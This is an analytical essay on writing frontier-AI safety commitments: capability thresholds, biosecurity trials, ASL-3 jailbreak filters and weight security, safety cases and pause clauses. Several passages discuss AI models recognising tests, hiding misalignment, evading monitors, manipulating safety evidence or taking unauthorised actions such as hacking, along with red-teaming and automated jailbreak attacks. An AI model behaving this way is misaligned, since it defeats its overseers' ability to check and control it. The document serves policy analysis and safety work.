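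Anthropic could act without delaying the release because it had started early. When it released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided that the model did not need ASL-3 but warned that the next ones might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company began implementing the standard when no model required it. Anthropic called the May decision precautionary and left itself free to remove or adjust the safeguards if further study showed that the model did not need them.

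The test results show why the company was unsure. The table gives scores from the February 2026 *Risk Report* for models under ASL-3 and weaker models under ASL-2, and the level Anthropic compared the scores to.

| Test | Comparison level | Under ASL-3 | Under ASL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score relative to people with only the internet | 2.8 times | 2.53 times (Opus 4) | 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
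| Long virology task for an AI agent | 0.8 | 0.91 (Opus 4.6) | 0.64 (Sonnet 4) |
| Virology questions with images | Experts: 22% | 48% (Opus 4.6) | 40% (Sonnet 3.7) |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human baseline | Above it on all four (Opus 4.6) | Below it on all four (Sonnet 4) |

Opus 4 fell just short of the threshold in the planning trial. People using it scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet, but every plan still contained critical failures. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte also questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but made errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding. The later Opus 4.6 scored well past the threshold on the virology task, but that task tests an AI agent working alone rather than a novice doing lab work.

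Anthropic now requires ASL-3 for every model that it judges, from automated tests, to be at least as generally capable as Opus 4. It reserves the expensive planning trials for weaker models, to find out whether they can do without the stricter safeguards. This is a sensible use of a testing budget if the strongest models will get the safeguards anyway. But as a result, Anthropic did not run the planning trial on Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the report, and learned less about how dangerous that model was.

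### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic most needed evidence from a real laboratory. In 2024 it had run a trial with eight people and basic procedures, and found no sign that Claude helped. But all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. This suggested tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing, might be less of an obstacle than many had thought.

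Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. A trial with the same two backers appeared in February 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, thanks Anthropic staff for help with the study, and describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. (LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.) Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer.

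The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions beyond the goals and had to pick their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

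The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (P = 0.759).

Some other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80 percent and 63 percent, a significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean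 AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

The trial had less power to detect an effect than its designers intended, because so few people finished. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, while subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

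The result is also hard to compare with Karnofsky's tripwire. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true success rate of about 2 to 13 percent, so the trial can't rule out his 10 percent. Real attackers would have a harder job, because they would also need to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and put the steps together. But they might have six months, whereas these participants had at most 156 hours.

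Tests on a screen gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. One possible explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the wet-lab trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Another is that novices did not know how to use the models well. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a photograph to the model. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which is some evidence that more use alone would not have helped.

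Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) suggest a third cause in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study of the participants' conversations. They report that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that the accuracy of such advice had improved by 2026. Better models might change little if novices failed because they lacked manual skill, but if they failed partly because of bad advice, the trial is weaker evidence about models that give good advice. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the laboratory evidence mixed and cites other work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

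### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would help convince other companies and governments to require safeguards too. In February 2026, it said this had mostly not happened and attributed this to a "zone of ambiguity" around the threshold for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies had not settled the matter either, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty gave others only a weak reason to act.

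The theory treated a developer's inability to show that its model is safe enough as if it would coincide with evidence that the model is dangerous. A developer with a commitment has to act once it can no longer show that its model is safe enough, but governments and rival companies that have made no such promise will probably want evidence of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic lost the ability to show that its model was safe enough, and nine months later it still had no convincing evidence of danger. A buffer lengthens the time between the two findings, because it is meant to trigger the safeguards before the danger is clear.

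A good reply is that a buffer is meant for precaution under doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, so it applied the safeguards, and it later judged the burden reasonable. If it had waited for laboratory proof, it would have gone nine months without them and then received a trial that found no significant effect on the main measure. OpenAI faced a similar doubt in 2026, when it could not rule out a Critical capability in its model Astra. The METR account of the wet-lab trial also recommends having tested safeguards ready before any trial shows an urgent need, because they can take months to develop.

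I find that reply convincing for safeguards a company can afford to run indefinitely.

The argument for taking precautions when in doubt is weaker when the precaution is more burdensome, such as a long halt to research, because the halt would never end if the doubt were never resolved. The argument also doesn't help persuade others. Anthropic called its May 2025 decision provisional but set no date or test result that would settle the question.

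Evidence can still bring people's views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk varied notably less once they had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Respondents also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. After this trial, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to METR. Anthropic had hoped to create a different kind of agreement.

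More frequent trials would help with the problem of late results. Four new frontier models came out while the wet-lab trial was running. The METR account proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each model are still reliable. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks, and the main obstacle to running more is finding skilled staff. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release if a trial shows this is needed, so it does not work for models whose weights are public.

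There is even less evidence at the next threshold, which concerns help for well-resourced teams making new weapons. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold. It found that most of the case depended on tests with perhaps fewer than ten human experts, only three of whom had given feedback on chemical weapons. Trials at this level are harder to run because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at designing something new is hard to define.

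A drafter can allow for this by writing two triggers into a commitment. The first would start the company's own safeguards when it can no longer show that a model is well below the tripwire. The second, a result named in advance, would require the company to tell governments and other developers that it believes the danger has arrived. This second trigger could use a figure like the example in the METR account, a trial in which AI raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. Naming the figure beforehand would let people who disagree about the risk argue about what the result would mean before they knew which side it favoured, though the evidence would not arrive any sooner.

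## Specifying the safeguards that must be in place

The "then" part of the Carnegie Endowment paper's weapons example requires the developer to stop users from getting weapons advice out of the model and to stop thieves from taking its weights.

### Why each safeguard needs the other

If users can easily jailbreak a model, a terrorist has no reason to steal its weights, because an ordinary account is enough. If a thief does copy the weights, any filters on the company's servers won't restrict how the copy is used.

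Karnofsky describes three ways to limit what users can get from a model. A developer can train the model to refuse, use other AI systems to spot and report harmful requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Only removal would still help if someone stole the model, but it is hard. The developer has to find all the relevant text before training, and leaving it out may make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Missing any of it means another expensive training run. Methods for making a trained model forget were not well established when he wrote.

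A safeguard standard should include how often the model refuses harmless requests, as well as how often attacks succeed. A model that refused every question about viruses would pass any test for misuse, but it would be useless to nurses and vaccine researchers.

### Models with public weights

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, adapt and run them. Both safeguards then fail, because every user can do what a thief would do. The Carnegie paper cites experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The developer's remaining options are to keep the weights private or to show that the model lacks the tripwire capability even after someone has fine-tuned it to misbehave. A developer that publishes the weights therefore relies almost entirely on its capability evaluations.

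Karnofsky suggests a possible rule against publishing the weights of any model with the tripwire capability, but he leaves open whether it would be justified. Publishing weights has large benefits, and some risks may be serious enough to require filters on a closed model but not to forbid an open one. But an open model is more dangerous than a closed one with the same capabilities, because nobody can add safeguards later. A drafter should therefore set the tripwire for publishing weights separately, instead of copying the one for closed models.

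Once one developer openly releases a model with the tripwire capability, filters on other companies' models protect much less, because an attacker can use the open model instead. Tests of marginal risk, such as Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3, rely on this reasoning. It can justify a single release, but if every developer relies on it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

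### Turning a vague standard into a checkable one

Karnofsky's example requires that "a determined actor would reliably fail" to get weapons advice. Nobody can check this until the commitment specifies who will try, for how long and with what access. The usual method is red-teaming, in which a team attacks the safeguards and the developer treats the safeguards as sufficient only if the team fails. The team can come from outside the company, as in 2024, when the UK's AI Safety Institute showed that it could easily jailbreak the models of the day.

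A safeguard's resistance to attack is reassuring only if the attackers were skilled. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could beat the hundreds of people in this programme. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it succeeded in October, almost three months early. Its automated system attacked three generations of filters with the same eight questions about biological weapons that the human participants had faced. It beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of filter and question and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can now test its filters much harder, but the result also means that the earlier human tests were weaker evidence of safety than they had seemed, and a well-equipped attacker might build a similar system.

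Security for model weights is harder to test in this way, because it depends on many separate practices and an attacker needs only one weak point. So companies have borrowed a scale from the research institute RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by which attackers each should stop. The table also shows where the upper levels appear in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies not yet at the frontier, and in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

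| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Where the documents use it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | METR: help with chemical or biological weapons |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking services | Anthropic's advice to the industry: new weapons, and automated AI research |
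| SL5 | Those services' top-priority operations | METR: automated AI research |

When the attacker is named, an auditor can check the company's defences against it. METR's template has the company hire a security organisation to do this whenever it believes it has moved up a security level. But the scale doesn't show which level a capability needs. For automated AI research, METR's template calls for protection against even a state's top-priority operations, while Anthropic recommends roughly SL4.

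### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

ASL-3 is the best-documented attempt to meet such a standard. In October 2024, seven months before it applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published its plan for them. It would prevent misuse in four layers:

- Access controls would let vetted customers, such as safety testers, use the model with looser filters.
- Classifiers, which are AI models trained to sort text, would check each request and each reply as the model wrote it.
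- Slower and more thorough checks would look at conversations afterwards, with a cheap model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks, for example by retraining the classifiers.

In early 2025, Anthropic published results for its first set of filters, the Constitutional Classifiers. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86 percent succeeded against an unprotected Claude model and 4.4 percent against a protected one. The filters increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and made the model 23.7 percent more expensive to run. These figures still matter because Anthropic now promises filters "at least as robust" as that first version.

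A filter that lets 4.4 percent of attempts succeed would not stop a determined user by itself. If someone made 100 independent attempts, at least one would work about 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.956¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one trick often blocks similar ones. But repeated attempts can still succeed, which is why the plan included later checks and a rapid response to catch users who keep trying. Red teams look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on almost any question, because someone making a weapon needs many answers, and finding a new trick for each one gives the company many chances to notice.

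To protect its model weights, Anthropic planned to give staff only temporary access, which would require a stated reason and a colleague's approval. It also planned to allow only approved software on work computers and to plant fake model weights to reveal intruders. In practice, the work centred on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave the company's systems. These limits slow theft because the weights are so large. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and a thief could send out only one megabyte per second unnoticed, the theft would take about 23 days.

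Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs". It added that some other companies had adopted similar filters for biological weapons.

Karnofsky gives a more mixed verdict in his post on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He calls the work on jailbreaks a partial success and believes Anthropic would not have reached the same robustness without something like its policy. Besides developing the classifiers, staff had to build them into products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude used the same classifiers.

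Karnofsky reports mixed results on security. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security work faster, which he thinks was good. But he worries that the focus on weights and outgoing data drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believes the company probably met that lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data.

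Anthropic settled on the lower standard on May 14, 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3. Until then, a footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats ASL-3 had to protect against, but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but it removed one of the harder parts of the standard. It also left ASL-3 short of SL3, which covers insiders.

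In May 2025, Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky found that the report changed later decisions, though it did not stop Anthropic from weakening a filter or granting an exemption. When someone proposed such a change, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain it in its next update.

### Fixed lists and case-by-case decisions

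Under METR's template, each capability threshold has its own requirements. A company whose model could help with weapons must secure the weights against most cybercrime groups and insiders before developing the model, and have robust filters before releasing it. Specific requirements help the company plan and let outsiders identify any it misses. The template is more flexible about hacking. The company chooses safeguards after studying whether the model would help attackers more than defenders.

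Under its first framework, Google DeepMind chose safeguards case by case, but it said a later version would match them to capability thresholds. The February 2025 revision did this for security by recommending a RAND security level for each Critical Capability Level. For misuse, staff were to write an argument that the safeguards were adequate, and a company body was to judge it.

The other companies have also moved towards judging arguments. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model rated High. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic decided that a specific list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". It kept the ASL-3 protections as a minimum for current models, but for higher thresholds it now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic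 harm has not become significantly more likely.

Fixed lists suit dangers that companies already understand, and ASL-3 shows that such a list can work. They suit unfamiliar dangers less well, because a company may spend months on a control that no longer matters. But replacing lists with arguments makes a commitment harder to enforce. An outsider can show that a company lacks a required control, but the strength of an argument is a matter of opinion. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

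### What no company can yet meet

Above ASL-3, the developer may have to protect its model weights from states. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build defences against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have a similar effect to a pause.

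Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models reach the automated-research threshold also defend against its own staff, including the chief executive. An employee could use internal tools with weaker filters, or secretly alter a model. The usual controls depend on trusting some senior person, so the company would need records and restrictions that even its leaders could not get around.

The remaining danger is that the model itself acts against its developers. No agreed test can rule this out for a highly capable model. A red team can measure how often a filter fails, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Some dangerous behaviour may also appear only in more advanced models, which would prevent developers from studying it in advance. If models do much of the research behind a safety assessment, they may be able to manipulate the evidence.

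### Safety cases

The main proposed substitute for a fixed standard is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer can choose its evidence but must show how it supports the conclusion.

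METR's template requires a company to make a safety case before it uses, even internally, a model that could automate AI research. The safety case can rest on inability (the model could not cause the harm), control (the company's restrictions would stop it from doing so) or alignment (the model would not try). Inability is the simplest to support, but it becomes less convincing as models improve, so developers will have to rely more on control and alignment.

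Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report sets out a similar argument in eight main claims. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's general behaviour is "very unlikely", and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

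Laying out the claims in this way helps a critic find the weak ones, but several claims can fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2 percent chance of hidden misalignment and that monitoring fails to stop a dangerous model 40 percent of the time. If these failures were independent, the risk would be 0.8 percent. But a model that hid its aims from the assessors may also be unusually good at evading monitors. If monitoring fails against such a model 90 percent of the time, the risk is 1.8 percent. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the evidence for each layer of protection would still hold if the others had failed.

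Karnofsky sees another weakness in safety cases, which is that a safety case starts from the premise that the company has met a standard, so the people writing it are under pressure to reach that conclusion. He prefers Risk Reports, which are supposed to describe the risk, however high or low. That may make the reports more honest, but a company can report a high risk and continue anyway.

### Low risk or an achievable goal

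The opening summary of the 2025 version of Anthropic's older policy promised safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Karnofsky had supported this approach to setting requirements but now thinks it was a mistake. The jailbreak goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable. For ASL-4, staff could either pursue ideas that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster if he aimed for a personal record rather than a world record.

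The comparison works best when every improvement reduces the risk. Better filters stop some would-be attackers even if a few get through. It works less well when a state is determined to steal a model, because one successful theft may be enough, even if the company's security has greatly improved. Under the original approach, the public could at least learn what safety would require, even if no company could achieve it.

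Anthropic's policy now lists both what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create new biological weapons, it recommends security of roughly SL4 for the industry but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. According to GovAI's analysis, at the automated-research threshold the company promises to pursue the relevant goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and reports its progress on them. The table shows the main goals as of October 2026.

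| Goal | Target date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks that beat human jailbreakers | January 1, 2027 | Completed early |
| Prototype of AI research under extreme security | First phase moved from May 15 to September 30, 2026 | Broadly achieved, but without matching physical security |
| Prototype check that outputs come from the right weights | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
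| Wider checks that Claude is trained and behaves as intended | October 1, 2026 | Retired, with some work less extensive than planned |
| Central records of AI development, searched by AI for threats | January 1, 2027 | Still a current goal |
| Broad improvements in security | July 1, 2027 | Still a current goal, now including data centres |

This record gives some support to Karnofsky's view. Anthropic finished several difficult projects on time and explained publicly why it had moved a deadline. But achievable goals can leave the hardest part of the problem without a deadline. The goal Anthropic retired concerned whether its models behave as intended, the problem for which the industry has no agreed test. Anthropic said it had stopped routinely checking its training data under this goal because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had tested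 its own arguments about the models' behaviour less thoroughly than intended.

The Roadmap said that models might automate AI research as soon as early 2027, and that Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals by then. When the company declared on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, the central records were not due for another seven weeks, and the broad security improvements were not due until July 2027. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

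## Writing the pause clause and its exceptions

A pause clause applies when a model reaches or nears the tripwire before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's delay of November 30, 2026 involved most of the choices a drafter has to make. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the public release of the company's newest model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it. Anthropic had found that its misuse filters were inadequate for more capable models, and it worried that the new model might take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

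### What stops, when it starts and what ends it

A company can stop releasing a model, stop using it internally, or stop training. Withholding release protects against misuse by customers. Restricting internal use protects against misuse by employees, and against the model sabotaging the company's work or breaking out of its systems. Only halting training prevents more dangerous weights from existing, so it is the strongest protection against theft.

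A company that promises only to "pause" can choose the kind of pause that hurts it least. A short delay to a release may do it little harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. That doesn't show how much halting training would hurt a company, since it would give rivals time to catch up. A drafter should therefore name the activity that stops for each missing safeguard, as METR did in 2023.

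The starting point is harder to set, because a model can be dangerous to store before anyone has confirmed what it can do. Training produces a series of saved copies of the weights, each usually a little more capable than the last. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, and evaluators take a copy on day 60 and need 15 days to test it. If it has the tripwire capability, the company finds out on day 75. By then it has kept that copy under weak security for 15 days, along with more capable ones made since. It can stop training and delete them all, but that won't help if someone has already stolen one.

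To protect against theft, the pause has to start at the buffer. The company can have the security ready before the run begins, or it can stop training when a saved copy comes near the tripwire and resume if tests rule the capability out. A ban on release can start later, since customers can't misuse a model before they have access to it.

The usual condition for ending a pause is that the safeguards are in place. But further tests may show that the model lacks the capability, or they may never settle the question. For that last case, the clause can set a review date on which the company must decide whether to continue the pause and explain its decision publicly. In November Anthropic gave a date, but the condition was that it be satisfied with its own progress. Outsiders can see whether the model comes out in January, but they can't tell from that whether the filters are good enough. They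 could judge this better if the condition were a figure, such as a maximum success rate for a named set of attacks.

Anthropic also plans to experiment with a pause that needs no trigger. It would wait two weeks before using a new frontier model to train later ones.

### The clauses in the first frameworks

The first three frameworks settled these questions in different ways.

| Framework | What would stop | When | Until |
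|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Training, release or both | Its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards | The safeguards for that level were in place |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release at High, and further development at Critical | It gave the model that rating even after counting the safeguards | Better safeguards lowered the rating |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Release or development, unless extra measures were enough | A model reached an early-warning threshold before safeguards were ready | The company judged its safeguards appropriate |

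Anthropic's clause was the easiest to check because the policy listed the safeguards for the next level. An outsider who learned that one of them was missing could say the company should have paused.

OpenAI set a higher bar for halting development than for withholding a release, which reflects how much more a company loses by halting. But its ratings accounted for safeguards, so whether it had to pause depended on how well it thought those safeguards worked. A company under pressure could avoid a pause by rating its own safeguards too generously.

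Google DeepMind's clause was the loosest. If safeguards weren't ready, the company could pause the work or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. It also chose the safeguards case by case, so critics had no fixed requirement to hold it to.

### Letting a company out of its promise

A careful company that pauses may hand the lead to a careless one. An escape clause lets it proceed without the required safeguards in that situation. METR suggested one in its 2023 page on responsible scaling policies, for a developer that considers the risk from its rivals' progress unacceptably high and has run out of other ways to prevent it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. Such a developer might continue while working with governments on limits that would apply to all developers, including itself.

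Under METR's condition, a developer invoking the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to state clearly that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks, and accept accountability for going ahead. This discourages developers from using the exception, since few companies want to tell a government that their product is dangerous. It also gives the government a warning it can act on.

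Karnofsky's sample wording in the Carnegie Endowment paper was much simpler. A company could stop following its commitments if someone who did not follow them was close to building more capable models. He now thinks METR's version relied too much on capability tests, and he would tone down the language about immediate risk. A company in the zone of ambiguity can't honestly announce that its model is dangerous, because it doesn't know whether it is. A drafter can instead require the company to announce that it can no longer show its model is safe and is proceeding anyway.

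Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency." GovAI explains that the example was a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI would help defend against. An ordinary competitor would not have qualified.

The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Any well-funded company with weaker filters could meet that condition. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The exception appeared in a footnote, and GovAI concludes that it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

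OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The requirement to acknowledge the change is useful, but the more careless other companies are, the easier it is for OpenAI to judge that its own adjustment adds little risk.

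### What version 3.0 changed

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contained that promise. Anthropic turned some of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to following them unilaterally.

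| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models in general | No training or release unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No general promise to wait |
| Help for novices with known weapons | ASL-3 required | Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong |
| Theft of weights by states | A planned ASL-4 security standard, never clearly defined | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
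| Automated AI research | A written case that Anthropic has reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels | A "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | A possible reason to lower Anthropic's own | The starting assumption |

The last row, which is easy to overlook, shows a change in Anthropic's default. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stricter ones if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Both versions let Anthropic go ahead when its competitors' safeguards are weak, but it no longer has to invoke an exception to do so.

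Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it promised to keep publishing its Roadmap of safety goals and its Risk Reports. The Risk Reports preserve some of the openness METR wanted from a company using an escape clause. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, its report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what Anthropic has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

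Two promises to delay remain in an appendix. The first applies when Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

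These promises cover few situations. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic said on November 10, 2026 that it had met. For the first promise to apply, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that nobody else was close. If a rival caught up during the delay, Anthropic could end it with the safeguards still missing. GovAI notes that it is also unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it still makes unconditionally.

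Later versions did not restore the old clause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate, and said that this had already been true in February. In the July version, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in cases that the appendix does not cover. The November delay shows that this freedom can matter in practice. But if Anthropic had released the model on schedule, nobody could have accused it of violating this wording.

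### Why Anthropic gave it up

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

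Anthropic also did not expect to meet its standard for later thresholds, because it thought the safeguards, such as security at RAND's SL5, might be impossible for any one developer to build. It considered defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

The third reason is that everyone involved has an incentive to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if declaring that it has would force the company to halt its research. The evidence is usually mixed, so staff don't have to lie. They can ask for one more test or give more weight to the tasks the model failed. Karnofsky says that under the old policy, the people writing risk assessments would constantly have had to argue that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards met the standard. He thinks this would have distorted the company's understanding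 of its own risks.

A decision from the last weeks of the old policy shows how much room it left for judgement. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it did not use the finding to avoid all scrutiny. But Anthropic was making a subjective judgement about whether the model had crossed a threshold that it expected would bring a burdensome obligation.

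Nine months later, when it had no general duty to pause, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research. This suggests that a duty to pause may have discouraged such declarations, but the evidence is weak because the models had also improved and the threshold's definition had changed.

A pause clause is flawed because it tempts a company to deny that its model has crossed a capability threshold. But removing the clause would give up the pause and leave some of the temptation, since any costly safeguard gives a company some reason to deny that it needs one. Having someone outside the company decide whether a threshold has been crossed would reduce the problem and keep the pause.

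### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics were angry less about the argument than about how firm Anthropic's old commitment had seemed. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum widely read in AI safety, said that the company's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound it to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens, and that he should hold Anthropic accountable for it. He said none had described it as conditional on other companies adopting similar policies. If Anthropic had intended that condition, he argued, it could have written it into the policy.

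In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated the revision as a question of trust. He wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Other critics said that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause, and that they had expected changes to the safeguards but not the removal of the structure.

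Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, as other new projects he had worked on did, and that he would never have agreed that only the details could change. In his own writing on if-then commitments, he had discussed escape clauses and placed more hope in regulation than in voluntary pauses. He accepted that there was probably some truth in the complaints about promises, but was surprised at how few critics could say who had promised what. He also wished that the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

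Some critics asked why Anthropic had not kept the clause and invoked the exception when it had to. Karnofsky did not think this would obviously have been wrong, but he considered the change urgent because staff were already planning around requirements he thought unreasonable. Another objection was that the revision would show regulators that companies won't restrain themselves. Karnofsky replied that this was true and that regulators ought to know it.

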